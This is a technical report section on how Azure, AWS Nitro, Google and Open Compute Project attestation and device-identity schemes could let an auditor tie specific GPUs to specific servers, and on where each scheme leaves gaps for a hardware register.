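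As far as Microsoft has described it, the Azure Integrated HSM only protects keys. A hardware security module (HSM) stores keys and uses them for cryptographic operations without releasing them. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, wrote that servers used to reach a central cluster of HSMs over the network, an arrangement that was hard to scale and impractical for some workloads. Microsoft therefore designed a small HSM chip and put it in every new Azure server in 2025.

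A signature made with a key in this chip may be good evidence that nobody has copied the key, but it doesn't identify the server, because software can create such keys, replace them or use them for any purpose. Kelly's diagram of the chip includes "platform attestation channels", so the HSM probably plays some part in attestation, but the slides describe no certificate that would let an outsider recognise a particular chip. They place the platform root of trust on a separate control module. They don't mention Cerberus by name, so it's worth asking Microsoft whether the newest servers still use a Cerberus chip as the root of trust.

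### The four questions for an Azure server

The private key is in the Cerberus chip, which may be on a part that a technician can unplug. Vaid describes a control module that holds the management controller, the root of trust and the flash memory for both the system and the controller, while the processors, memory slots and expansion slots stay on the main board. A standard connector lets different companies fit their own control modules to the same board. If a technician replaces a failed module, the server will have a new identity but the same processors and GPUs. If the technician repairs the old module and fits it to a different machine, the old identity will move with it. A register should therefore list the Cerberus key under the control module and record separately which board the module is plugged into.

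Microsoft's certificate authority signs the Cerberus chip's identity certificate. Any authority the manifest allows can sign a component's certificate, so an auditor cannot assume the signer is Microsoft.

As for who can check, the only recipient that Microsoft names is its own Host Attestation Service. This service compares a server's measurements with the expected ones and decides whether the server may join Azure and run customers' work. Microsoft does not appear to offer customers or auditors a way to challenge a Cerberus chip themselves. The protocol doesn't rule it out, though. Anyone with the right root certificate can check a reply, and Weimer and Hamdy include a second method, "Message Unseal", which they wrote with an external verifier in mind. An auditor could use it like this:

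1. The auditor checks the chip's certificate chain and works out the exact values that its measurement registers should hold.
2. The auditor picks a random seed, derives a signing key and an encryption key from it, and encrypts a secret with the encryption key.
3. The auditor writes a sealing policy, which lists the required register values, and authenticates the package with a keyed hash: sig = HMAC(signing key, ciphertext ‖ sealing policy).
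4. The server receives the package, along with the seed in a form that only this Cerberus chip can recover.
5. The chip derives the same two keys and checks the keyed hash. If its registers match the policy, it releases the encryption key, and the server can decrypt the secret and send it back.

A correct answer would show that this chip took part and was in the expected state. The auditor must use a new secret each time because the chip will release the same key to anyone who repeats the request while the registers are unchanged.

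Outsiders can get some independent assurance about the firmware behind the hashes. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Russinovich and Kelly, 2023) describes a scheme by Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project in which outside reviewers examine a device's firmware and publish a short signed assessment. AMD was among the first to try it, for its MI300X GPUs. An auditor could match an assessment to a measurement and learn that someone other than the maker or the operator had examined that code. The assessment applies to every device with the same firmware, so it can't be used to tell one GPU from another.

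Like a Titan key, a Cerberus key moves with its server and can still produce valid signatures anywhere. Cerberus also doesn't check who is switching the machine on. *The PIT-Cerberus Framework* (Podder, Sovereign and colleagues, 2024) adds such a check for servers in transit. The root of trust keeps the server locked until a company's own server confirms that an authorised user has asked to unlock it. The firmware company AMI was testing the system at the time. The system would make a stolen server harder to use, and its record of unlocking requests could help an auditor trace legitimate moves. But Podder and colleagues assume that nobody opens the machine and replaces the root-of-trust chip, which an operator with its own technicians could easily do.

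## AWS Nitro: a hardware identity inside and a virtual identity outside

Unlike Titan and Cerberus, Nitro gives customers signed evidence that anyone they share it with can check against a root certificate that Amazon publishes. However, this evidence describes a rented virtual machine, not the server underneath. The server has its own identity, which only Amazon's systems seem to check. An auditor who mistakes the virtual machine's identity for the server's could count one GPU several times, or count a GPU that isn't there.

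### Cards, chip and hypervisor

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. In its main design paper on Nitro, AWS (2024) describes the system as the platform for every EC2 instance launched since the beginning of 2018.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes two domains in a server. The main board has the CPUs that run customers' software. The Nitro cards are separate small computers, usually in the same enclosure, that handle networking, storage and management. Annapurna Labs, which Amazon acquired in 2015, designs the cards' hardware. The most important card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's hardware root of trust, and all of Amazon's management commands reach the server through it.

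The Controller directs the Nitro Security Chip, which is on the main board. The chip can hold the CPUs in reset and stops them from rewriting firmware. The third component, the Nitro Hypervisor, is a small program that divides the CPUs and memory among virtual machines and assigns GPUs and other accelerators to them. On "bare metal" instances, where one customer has the whole main board, AWS leaves the hypervisor out.

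Amazon isn't consistent about which part is the root of trust. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of conference slides, gives that label to the Security Chip. In the design paper, the Controller is the root, and the Security Chip extends its control to the main board. A register keeper needs to know which is right because a technician can separate the two parts. In EC2's Mac servers, the Controller is obviously a separate part, sharing a metal enclosure with a Mac Mini and connecting to it by Thunderbolt.

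### How a Nitro server starts

AWS gives roughly this sequence for its most recent hardware:

1. The Security Chip holds the CPUs in reset, along with the management controller if the server has one.
2. The Nitro Controller runs code from its boot ROM, which measures and verifies the early firmware in the attached flash memory.
3. If the firmware hasn't changed, the Controller uses keys locked in a TPM to decrypt further keys, and with those it decrypts the data that it needs to continue. If the firmware has changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS removes the server from service.
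4. The Controller verifies the BIOS, the management controller's firmware and all other system firmware. It keeps firmware for the whole system on an encrypted drive of its own.
5. The Controller tells the Security Chip to release the CPUs.
6. If the server needs a hypervisor, the Controller presents a known-good copy to the main board as a read-only boot drive.

Step 3 resembles Titan's sealed credential, which also opens only for the right software. AWS also used formal methods on the boot ROM, because a bug there would be part of the physical chip. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that code behaves as specified.

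"All other system firmware" in step 4 could include a GPU board's firmware. AWS doesn't name GPUs there, and it mentions accelerators only as devices that the hypervisor assigns. So when a server starts correctly, Amazon has good evidence about the main board but uncertain evidence about the accelerators.

### How the Controller proves itself to Amazon

The design paper explains how Amazon's control systems authenticate to the Controller much more clearly than how the Controller authenticates to them. Every management command must be cryptographically authenticated, each control system may send only the commands its job requires, and the Controller logs every command. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that the Controller never initiates communication on the control network. It waits for commands, and the control systems have to retrieve its logs.

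The best public evidence about the Controller's own credential comes from NCC Group, which AWS hired in late 2022 to review Nitro's management interfaces. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of their report, Redford and Kuan (2023) list an internal AWS document on the "EC2 public key infrastructure" among the material they read, and describe this infrastructure as the basis of trust between EC2's internal components. The Controller therefore probably has a certificate from an internal Amazon authority, though neither they nor AWS describe one.

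Redford and Kuan write that protection of the software begins at manufacture, and that the process by which a system starts and "acquires an identity" is secure from that point on. AWS can return a component to its initial secure state and then identify it again. They also write that nobody can move a component to another environment, because both the component and the environment check for this. Presumably this means that Amazon's systems would refuse a misplaced card, since a check cannot physically stop someone from moving it. Redford and Kuan don't specify whether a component keeps its old key after AWS resets it. If it gets a new one, a register could list the same card twice.

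NCC Group tested seven claims about keeping Amazon's staff away from customers' data, including that no employee can log in to a server and that servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes NCC Group's finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System" that would compromise these claims.

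That finding concerns the design. Redford and Kuan interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did no hands-on testing, and the Nitro cards, their firmware, the hypervisor and physical security were out of scope. They state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches the design. Their work is still useful evidence against the worry that a single Amazon employee could tamper with a server remotely, but it provides almost no evidence about an operator that opens its own servers. None of the seven claims is about proving a server's identity to an outsider.

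### The document a customer receives

Amazon first offered signed evidence with Nitro Enclaves in 2020. An enclave is a locked-down virtual machine that a customer creates inside an instance, for work such as handling medical records. It takes CPUs and memory from its parent instance and has no permanent storage.

Software in the enclave can request an attestation document from the hypervisor. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists every field in the document. The last column of the table below gives the answer to the register keeper's question for each field.

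| Field | What it contains | Does it name a board, a serial number or an accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | An identifier for the hypervisor module that issued the document | No, and AWS doesn't appear to publish any list linking these identifiers to servers |
| timestamp | The time of creation, in milliseconds | No |
| digest | The name of the hash function, SHA-384 | No |
| pcrs | The measurements | No |
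| certificate | A certificate for the key that signed the document | No, it names the issuing module |
| cabundle | The other certificates, up to Amazon's root | No, though some of their names refer to a zone or an instance |
| public_key | An optional key supplied by the enclave's software | No |
| user_data | Up to 1,024 bytes of the software's choice | Only if the software writes one there |
| nonce | An optional random value from the verifier | No |

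The user_data field could mislead an auditor most easily. A customer could write the serial numbers of eight H100s into it, and Amazon's signature would cover them. But the hypervisor signs whatever the software supplies, so the list would still be only the customer's claim. It becomes better evidence if the auditor has read the software, knows how it obtained the numbers, and can confirm from the measurements that this software was running.

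AWS calls the measurements PCRs, after the registers in a TPM. In an enclave document, PCR0 covers the whole software image, PCR1 its kernel and start-up code, and PCR2 the customer's application. The security firm Trail of Bits worked out the formulas, and in Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* the first one is

PCR0 = SHA384(48 zero bytes ‖ SHA384(kernel ‖ command line ‖ all file archives))

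The archives hold the enclave's start-up files and the customer's application. Because the formula simply joins these parts together, someone could move bytes from one archive to an adjacent one without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this but recommended checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well.

PCR3 is a hash of the parent instance's role, a named set of permissions that the customer attaches to it. PCR4 is a hash of the parent's identifier. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives the recipe:

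PCR4 = SHA384(48 zero bytes ‖ instance identifier)

An auditor who knows which instance a customer claims to be using can compute this value and compare it with the reported one. This helps catch a customer who claims to have enclaves on eight instances but answers every challenge from one of them, since eight instances would give eight different values. But EC2 assigns the identifier to a virtual machine, so it stays the same when a customer stops an instance and starts it again, even though the instance usually runs on a different server afterward.

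### Checking the document

The auditor can't send a nonce straight to the hypervisor. The customer's software has to pass it on when it requests the document, and then send the document back. Gonzalez, in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, works through most of the remaining checks in code:

1. Decode the file. It uses CBOR, a compact binary format, inside a signed envelope with four parts: a header that names the signature algorithm, a second header that AWS leaves empty, the payload with the fields above, and a signature of exactly 96 bytes.
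2. Obtain Amazon's root certificate separately, instead of using the copy in the document, and compare its fingerprint with the one that AWS publishes.
3. Follow the certificates from the signing key up to that root, verifying each signature and checking that each certificate is within its dates.
4. Rebuild the exact message that the hypervisor signed, from the first header and the payload. Verify the signature with the public key in the signing certificate. The algorithm is ECDSA on a standard elliptic curve called P-384.
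5. Compare the nonce with the one sent. Without a nonce, only Amazon's timestamp shows when the hypervisor created the document.
6. Compare the measurements with the expected values.

If a customer starts an enclave in debug mode, AWS fills every measurement in the attestation document with zeroes. The document's signature is still valid, so an auditor who skips step 6 would accept it.

The root certificate lasts 30 years, but the signing certificate expires three hours after issue. A document in the register's archive will therefore fail the date check in step 3 by the next day, so the keeper should run all the checks on arrival and record the time and the result. Anyone who reuses Gonzalez's sample code will need to add a check for expiry, because the code switches off date checking when it verifies the chain. AWS instructs verifiers to switch off the check for revoked certificates. The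 three-hour limit partly replaces that check for the signing key, because a thief could not use a stolen key for long.

Relying on an attestation document still requires trusting Amazon, even if the document passes every check. Trail of Bits notes that AWS owns both the attestation key and the infrastructure, so if AWS is compromised or acts maliciously, "it's game over". Trail of Bits contrasts this with Intel's SGX enclaves, where Intel controls the attestation key and the cloud company runs the machines.

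How much this matters depends on whom the register's keeper is checking. If the keeper doubts a company that rents computers from Amazon, the document is fairly strong evidence of what software that company ran, because Amazon is a separate party with little reason to lie for that customer. If the keeper doubts Amazon itself, the document is only Amazon's own claim about its own conduct.

### NitroTPM and instances with GPUs

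An enclave document provides little evidence about AI work, which normally runs in the parent instance with the GPUs. Amazon extended signed evidence to whole instances in two steps. The first was NitroTPM, launched in 2022, a virtual TPM that the Nitro System provides to an instance as if it were a chip on the instance's board. Wilson's timeline labels it "Platform identity & key management", but the platform here is the virtual machine.

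On 23 September 2025, AWS (2025) announced EC2 instance attestation, which uses NitroTPM and works on instances "with AI chips and GPUs". According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the customer first builds a disk image designed for attestation and records its reference measurements. An instance started from that image can then request a signed document containing its own measurements, which a verifier compares with the reference measurements. Amazon's key management service can do this comparison and refuse to decrypt data for an instance that doesn't match.

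The NitroTPM document has almost the same fields as the enclave document and leads to the same Amazon root, but its measurements have different meanings. PCR4, for example, is a hash of the parent instance's identifier in an enclave document but covers the programs that start the operating system in a NitroTPM document. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* shows that the two can be told apart by the measurement field, which is named nitrotpm_pcrs instead of pcrs. A program that treated the two documents alike could record a software hash as an instance's identity.

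AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* recommends three measurements for checking an instance. PCR4 covers the boot programs, which contain hashes of the code they may load next, so this one value can describe everything the instance will run. PCR12 covers the command line given to the boot program, and PCR7 covers the policy on which signed boot programs may start. All three depend on the image and its settings, so a thousand instances started from one image with the same settings should report the same values. The measurements therefore can't be used to count machines.

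Three other PCRs have headings that sound more like evidence about hardware. PCR0 and PCR1 are headed "Core System Firmware Executable Code" and "Core System Firmware Data", but AWS keeps both at constant values so that it can update its early boot code without breaking customers' checks. PCR6 is headed "Host Platform Manufacturer Specifics". AWS doesn't explain what PCR6 contains on an EC2 instance or use it to validate the instance, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as a serial number.

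Many current AI instances support NitroTPM. As of July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed P5 instances, which have NVIDIA H100s, several P6 types with newer NVIDIA GPUs, and instances with Trainium2, one of Amazon's own AI chips. It did not list the older P4 instances, which have NVIDIA A100s. NitroTPM doesn't work on bare metal instances or on Amazon hardware installed in customers' buildings.

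NitroTPM support on a P5 instance means that AWS will sign a description of the software on a virtual machine that has H100s. The signed document has no field for the instance type or the number of GPUs. The image probably contains NVIDIA's driver, and the measurements would cover it, but the same image could start on an instance with no GPU. An auditor would need Amazon's own record of the instance to learn even the accelerator model. A customer can change an instance's type after launch, as long as the new type supports NitroTPM, so that record would have to cover the exact time when AWS signed the document.

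### What the Isolation Engine proves

In 2026 Amazon released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Amazon's engineers proved four properties of the engine's code:

- Nobody without authorisation can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
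- Each verified request to the engine does exactly what its specification requires.
- The code never stops with a runtime error.
- The code never makes memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

According to Wilson, the proofs run to 330,000 lines, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checks them. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an earlier announcement by the verification team, put the figure at about 260,000 lines. It also explained that the engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach.

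The proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. So far they cover the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The engine is available only on instances with Graviton5, Amazon's own CPU, which the P5, P6 and Trainium2 instances do not use.

Isolation supports an attestation document indirectly, because if a neighbouring virtual machine could rewrite an instance's memory, the running software might no longer match what was measured. But the proof of isolation, like an OCP-SAFE firmware assessment, applies equally to every server with the same code. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. That would give outsiders much better evidence about the engine than NCC Group's interviews gave them about the rest of Nitro, but it wouldn't show which boards Amazon owns.

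### Two keys, two sets of answers

The Nitro Controller most likely holds the private keys behind the server's identity. Redford and Kuan report that the keys Nitro hardware uses directly are on encrypted local storage, which a tamper-resistant TPM protects. The hypervisor signs attestation documents with a different key. Gonzalez states that AWS never exposes this key, but AWS doesn't appear to specify which physical part holds it.

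Amazon's internal EC2 authority probably signs for the Nitro Controller, while a separately named authority, the AWS Nitro Attestation PKI, signs for attestation documents. The published root belongs to the Attestation PKI, so it may not be able to authenticate a Nitro card.

Outsiders have no known way to challenge the Controller, which responds only to commands from Amazon's control systems. Anyone can check an attestation document if a customer is willing to request one. A keeper could rent an instance and request one, but would learn only about the keeper's own virtual machine.

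If a technician moves a Nitro card to another server, its stored keys presumably move with it, while the CPUs and GPUs stay behind. Removing a GPU doesn't necessarily change the hardware identity or the virtual one. An instance can also move to another server without anyone touching the hardware.

A register should therefore keep Nitro documents in a table of virtual machines, with the time of each check, and leave them out of the chip count. To connect a document to hardware, the register's keeper would need a signed statement from Amazon naming the server that hosted the instance at that time, the server's Nitro Controller and the accelerators assigned to the instance. Amazon must hold most of this information to run EC2, but it doesn't appear to offer such a statement to outsiders.

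## Linking a particular accelerator to the operator's identity

An operator can link its own signed identity to an accelerator by signing an inventory that lists the server's root of trust and accelerators together, or by issuing a certificate for a key inside the accelerator. The statement a register keeper would need from Amazon is a kind of signed inventory. Google has published a design for such an inventory, and the Open Compute Project is drafting a standard for putting an operator's certificate on another company's chip.

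For example, a server might have an operator anchor on its motherboard and eight GPUs, A to H, in positions 1 to 8. If a technician replaces GPU C, in position 3, with GPU J, a genuine part of the same model with the same firmware, the register keeper needs to find out that C has been removed and J installed.

### Google's signed list of parts

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes servers with several roots of trust, each of which measures one part of the machine. One might measure the software that starts on the main processor, and another the software on a plug-in network card. Google writes down what each machine should contain in a signed file called an attestation policy. For every root of trust, the policy gives:

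- the root certificate that a verifier should use to check its signatures
- its hardware identity, which is globally unique
- the firmware it should be running
- the measurements it should report for each stage of start-up
- a name for it
- its physical position in the machine, which Google's repair systems use

Google doesn't give a GPU as an example. But if each GPU has a root of trust that can sign reports, as an H100 does, the policy for the example server would have at least nine entries, one for the anchor and one for each GPU. Google's signature links the anchor to GPU C by covering both identities in the same file. Microsoft's Cerberus manifests match components by type, so they have no entry that would distinguish GPU C from GPU J.

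Google creates a model of the expected hardware when it assembles or repairs a machine. Its control software combines this model with the list of software the machine should run, signs the resulting policy and stores it on the machine, so checks don't depend on a central database. Each policy has its own revocation number to prevent someone from restoring an old policy that still has a valid signature.

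The check happens at several points, including just before Google gives a machine work:

1. The verifier, which may be the service that schedules jobs, fetches the policy from the machine. It checks Google's signature and looks up the policy's number in a local copy of the revocation list.
2. It sends a request containing a nonce to every root of trust. A controller on the machine passes the requests along and collects the signed replies.
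3. It follows each reply's certificates up to the root named in the policy. It compares the hardware and firmware identities in those certificates with the policy, and checks the nonce.
4. It compares the measurements with the expected values.

If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials for its jobs.

### What the check reports when somebody swaps a GPU

Applying these rules to position 3 gives the following results:

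| What happened | Signature and root | Hardware identity | Firmware and measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is still there | Valid | Matches | Match | Pass |
| J replaced C, and the policy still lists C | Valid | J instead of C | Match | Fail |
| J replaced C, and Google issued a new policy | Valid | Matches | Match | Pass |
| C is there with altered firmware | Valid | Matches | Don't match | Fail |
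| C is missing | No reply | None | None | Fail |

In the second case, everything the chipmaker has signed about J is correct, and only the hardware identity reveals the swap. Google then stops using the machine for customers' jobs and alerts its repair system. That system first tries reinstalling the software, which won't bring C back.

A failed check is weak evidence of a swap unless the keeper knows which item failed. Google says most failures come from bugs in software updates. Even a hardware mismatch can have a harmless cause. NVIDIA warns that repairing a Hopper GPU's memory by permanently turning off faulty channels changes the GPU's measurements, and that older drivers then report a failed attestation. The repaired GPU keeps its identity, whereas J has the expected measurements but a different identity.

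The third case matters more to a register. Data centres replace broken GPUs all the time, and once Google has updated the policy, J belongs in position 3 as much as C did. An auditor who receives only a "pass" before and after the repair will never learn that anything changed. The auditor needs the policy each time to compare the eight hardware identities with the previous eight.

Reference values that chipmakers publish can't replace this comparison, because they describe a product model rather than an individual device. For example, each NVIDIA ConnectX-8 network card signs a hash of its own hardware configuration, but NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows that the company leaves this hash out of the reference file.

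The source of an inventory's identities also matters. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, an early draft by Blocker, Bodner and other engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, requires each accelerator card to carry a small memory chip with its product name and serial number. The server reads this chip before it authenticates the card cryptographically. The draft doesn't describe any signature on the serial number. A technician who could write C's serial number to J's memory chip would make J appear as C in an inventory based on that chip, but not in one that takes the identity from the certificates, as Google's does.

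Some servers may do the whole check internally. OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for platform roots of trust, plans to support this. According to OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, its firmware can query network cards, storage controllers and accelerators and evaluate their replies without any outside connection. As with Cerberus, an auditor should ask for the GPUs' signed replies as well as the result of the check.

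Physical position is the weakest entry in the policy. Google gives no special trust to the controller that carries the messages, because the controller can't forge a GPU's signature, but it does decide where each request goes. If C and D swapped places, the controller could still collect eight correct replies by sending each request to the GPU named in it. An operator could even keep C in another building and forward its request there for C to sign. The replies prove that C took part, and the policy shows that Google assigned C to this server, but neither measures how far away C was.

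### Whose root the GPU leads to

Google recommends that a root of trust's certificates chain to its manufacturer's root certificate. This helps machines recover from serious firmware flaws. As in the H100, new firmware gives the device a new attestation key and certificate, so a verifier can tell that the flawed firmware has been replaced.

In the example, the chipmaker would sign for each GPU, and Google would sign for the anchor and the inventory. The GPUs wouldn't get competing identities, just as they wouldn't in a Cerberus server that keeps chipmakers' certificates. An auditor who trusts the chipmaker's root could confirm that J is genuine without trusting Google, and would have to trust Google only for the claim that J belongs in this server.

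To repeat the check, an outside auditor would need the policy, the public key that verifies it, the current revocation list, and nine signed replies to the auditor's own nonce. Google does not appear to offer these to outsiders, although its verifier already handles the same kinds of data.

### Why put an operator certificate on the GPU as well?

The Open Compute Project's draft Device Identity Provisioning specification gives five reasons for operator certificates. Two came up earlier: an operator can check devices from many makers against one root, and the certificates remain trustworthy if someone later steals a chipmaker's signing keys.

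An operator can certify a key that depends partly on a secret it added itself, so someone who copied the factory secret while the chip was in transit can't reproduce that key.

An operator can also choose a key that the device derives from particular firmware or settings. The key's certificate is usable only while the device has that firmware or those settings, so a valid reply is indirect evidence that they haven't changed.

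Several organisations can also certify the same device. The draft describes an operator leasing a device to a tenant that wants a certificate under its own root. Each party can certify a different key, depending on which changes it cares about. If the chipmaker, the operator and a tenant each certified the eight GPUs in the example, there would be 24 identity certificates in total.

Before this draft, the Open Compute Project's 2023 attestation specification already let an owner issue a certificate for the same public identity key that the device's maker had certified. The project also warned that some devices have too little storage for both. If the owner overwrites the maker's certificates, nobody can securely return the device to its original state in the field, and it has to go back to the maker.

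### Eight slots for certificates

SPDM, the protocol a server uses to query its components, avoids the storage conflict by giving a device up to eight certificate slots, numbered 0 to 7. The exchange follows the same order as in Cerberus but adds a request for signed measurements at the end. A slot number in the request selects which certificate chain the device uses.

The chipmaker's certificate chain goes in slot 0, which leaves slots 1 to 7 for others. The open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance maintains Caliptra, a root-of-trust block inside some chips. The group's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* by default assigns slot 0 to the chipmaker and makes it read-only, leaves slot 1 empty, and gives slot 2 to the owner and slot 3 to a tenant. Other devices may use a different order, so a register should record which root a chain leads to and not rely on the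 slot number to identify it.

An auditor who reads the operator's slot may not get a complete certificate chain. Because devices have limited storage, the draft doesn't require them to return the certificates between the operator's root and the device's identity certificate. The auditor would have to get any missing certificates from the operator.

### The operator may certify a different key

A Caliptra chip has several identity keys. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), which reached version 2.0 in July 2025, builds them up in this order:

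| Key | What the chip derives it from | What signs its certificate in the chipmaker's chain |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID (initial device identity) | The factory secret | The chipmaker's authority |
| LDevID (local device identity) | The factory secret and any entropy the owner has added | The IDevID key |
| FMC Alias | All of the above, the first firmware, and the chip's security settings | The LDevID key |
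| RT Alias | All of the above and the main firmware | The FMC Alias key |

Entropy here means random bits that the owner burns permanently into the chip's fuses. There is room for 32 bytes, which the specification divides into four parts in one passage and two in another. After the next reset, the chip has a new LDevID key. For the step below LDevID, the chip computes roughly

new secret = HMAC(LDevID secret, Hash(first firmware) ‖ security settings)

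and derives the FMC Alias key from the result. HMAC is a keyed hash, so the new secret doesn't reveal the old one.

Suppose the eight GPUs in the example were a future model with Caliptra inside, and the operator certified each GPU's LDevID key. GPU C would then have these two chains:

Slot 0: chipmaker's root → IDevID → LDevID → FMC Alias → RT Alias

Slot 2: operator's root → LDevID → FMC Alias → RT Alias

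The chipmaker certifies C's IDevID public key, and the operator certifies its LDevID public key. A register that identified chips by certified public key would therefore list C twice and count the server's eight GPUs as sixteen. Using the certificates' serial numbers instead would produce the same double count, because Caliptra calculates each serial number from a hash of the public key in that certificate.

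What ties the two together is the LDevID certificate in slot 0, which C's own IDevID key has signed. The auditor can:

1. check the chipmaker's signature on the IDevID certificate
2. use the IDevID public key to check the signature on the LDevID certificate in slot 0
3. confirm that the LDevID public key there is identical to the one in the operator's certificate
4. send a fresh nonce to each slot and check both replies

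If all four steps succeed, the register can record one GPU with two certificates. An operator that hands over only its own certificate leaves out the evidence the auditor needs for steps 1 and 2.

The Caliptra specification allows an owner to certify IDevID instead, which would give both certificates the same public key and make them easy to match. But the slot guide lists only LDevID and the two alias keys for this purpose, and according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands*, a certificate request for IDevID is available only during manufacture. In practice, anyone building a register should expect the keys to differ.

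Because of this difference, the operator's certificate can protect a register against a copied factory secret, which the chipmaker's can't. A thief who copied C's factory secret before delivery could derive C's IDevID key on another machine, use it to sign a false LDevID certificate and pass any check based on slot 0. But if the operator added its own entropy when C arrived, the thief couldn't derive the real LDevID key and would fail a challenge under the operator's certificate.

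This protection depends on what the operator did when the chip arrived. CHIPS Alliance doesn't require owners to add entropy, and without that entropy a thief with the factory secret could derive LDevID too. It also says an owner must not rely on IDevID alone when first accepting an LDevID key, since a thief could have signed that key. The owner needs other evidence that the key came from the chip it received, such as a direct connection in a controlled room. An outside auditor who wasn't present should ask how the operator confirmed the key's source and whether it added entropy.

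Both the chipmaker and the owner sign a Caliptra chip's firmware, and the FMC Alias certificate, which is part of the chipmaker's own chain, includes a hash of the owner's public keys. An auditor could therefore also recognise the operator's firmware key without reading slot 2. This is limited evidence that the chip belongs to the operator, because anyone with a copy of the signed firmware could presumably run it on their own chip.

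### A request that shows where the key is

Before certifying C's LDevID key, the operator has to know that the key is in C. Normally, a device asks for a certificate by sending a certificate signing request, which contains its public key and a signature made with the matching private key. SPDM has a command for this, GET_CSR. But the signature proves only that somebody holds the private key. An insider could create a key pair on a laptop, send the request in C's name and receive an operator certificate for a key that isn't in C.

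The Open Compute Project's draft solves this by putting the request in a signed envelope. The device signs the envelope with an attestation key that already has a certificate chain. The envelope also contains the verifier's nonce and a list of the inputs from which the device derived the new key. Some devices can't sign an ordinary request with their LDevID key, so the draft lets them fill that signature with zeroes and rely on the envelope for proof.

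For GPU C, the slot guide's procedure would go like this:

1. The operator challenges C through slot 0 and checks the chipmaker's certificates.
2. It asks C which keys it has and which slot is for the owner. C reports three keys, with LDevID as number 1.
3. It requests an envelope for key 1 and supplies a nonce.
4. C's firmware puts the LDevID public key and the nonce in the envelope and signs it with the RT Alias key.
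5. The operator checks the envelope. Its certificate authority then signs a certificate for the LDevID key.
6. The operator installs the new chain in slot 2 with the SET_CERTIFICATE command.
7. It reads the chain back, checks it, and uses slot 2 for later challenges.

Caliptra accepts step 6 only from someone with the right credentials. Otherwise an attacker could install a false certificate, block the rightful owner's slot, or rewrite a slot so often that the chip's flash memory wore out. Caliptra also logs these operations, and an auditor might ask to see the log when an operator claims to have enrolled a GPU on a certain date.

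*Remote Attestation with CSRs* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, addresses the same weakness in the opposite way, by putting the attestation evidence inside the certificate request.

### The operator relies on the chipmaker when it signs

In steps 1 and 5, the operator relies on the chipmaker's certificates to decide that C is genuine. The draft says that issuing an operator certificate "necessarily involves relying on the trustworthiness of the vendor's PKI", meaning the chipmaker's system of keys and certificates. It adds that this reliance lasts only until the operator has signed the certificate, and that an operator may have other evidence that a device is authentic.

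So the operator's signature on C isn't independent evidence that C is a real GPU. If a thief already had the chipmaker's signing key when the operator enrolled C, the operator could have certified a fake in good faith, and its certificate would seem to confirm that the fake was real. The operator could also inherit errors made at the factory. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that with Caliptra 1.0 alone, an attacker positioned between a new chip and the chipmaker's authority could submit their own request and get a certificate for the wrong key. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the chip's request.

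If the chipmaker's key is stolen after the operator has signed, the operator's certificate is still good evidence about C, while a newly presented chipmaker's certificate might be a forgery. The date of issue therefore matters, but the operator writes it into the certificate and could backdate it, so a register should record when it first received each operator certificate.

### Comparing the inventory and the certificate

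| | Signed inventory | Operator certificate on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator signs | A list of the parts that belong in one server | A public key inside one GPU |
| A stranger's GPU replaces C | The check fails on hardware identity | The new GPU has no operator certificate, and C still has one |
| The operator moves C to another of its servers | Both servers need new inventories | The certificate stays valid |
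| What the GPU must support | Signed reports under the chipmaker's certificate | Additional slots and a way to fill them |
| How an auditor knows the GPU is genuine | From the chipmaker's certificate | From the operator's earlier check of the chipmaker's certificate |

An operator certificate doesn't identify a server. If J came from the operator's own stock of spare parts, it would probably have an operator certificate before the technician installed it. All eight GPUs would give valid replies under the operator's root both before and after the swap. The auditor would notice the change only by comparing individual keys.

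Linking a GPU to a particular motherboard therefore takes an inventory, not just a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the operator once enrolled the GPU, and it gives protection if someone has stolen the factory secret or, later, the chipmaker's signing keys. The two also work together, since Google's policy has a field for the root that each component's certificates should lead to, and an operator could put its own root there. A register would be better with the chipmaker's chain as well, because that is the only part an operator can't produce by itself.

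### What the draft leaves unfinished

A January 2026 copy of the Device Identity Provisioning draft still has "TODO" under several headings. It doesn't explain how an operator discovers which keys a device has, and has no section yet on confidential computing. It names the commands for installing a certificate and for choosing one during attestation, but leaves the details for later. Revocation is outside its scope.

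The draft also allows a device to return an envelope without a signature, which defeats the envelope's purpose. Its text requires the nonce to match the request, but its data format marks the nonce as optional. Until the Open Compute Project resolves these problems, an auditor should ask for proof that the operator required both a signature and a matching nonce.

In *Device Identity Provisioning* (2025), Fabrizio Damato, an AMD engineer who contributed to the draft, proposed text for some of the gaps, including a procedure for installing certificates. A reviewer pointed out that the operator supplies only the upper part of a certificate chain, so the specification should tell devices to attach their own firmware certificates below it. Otherwise, a device could return a chain that stops before the key that signs its replies.

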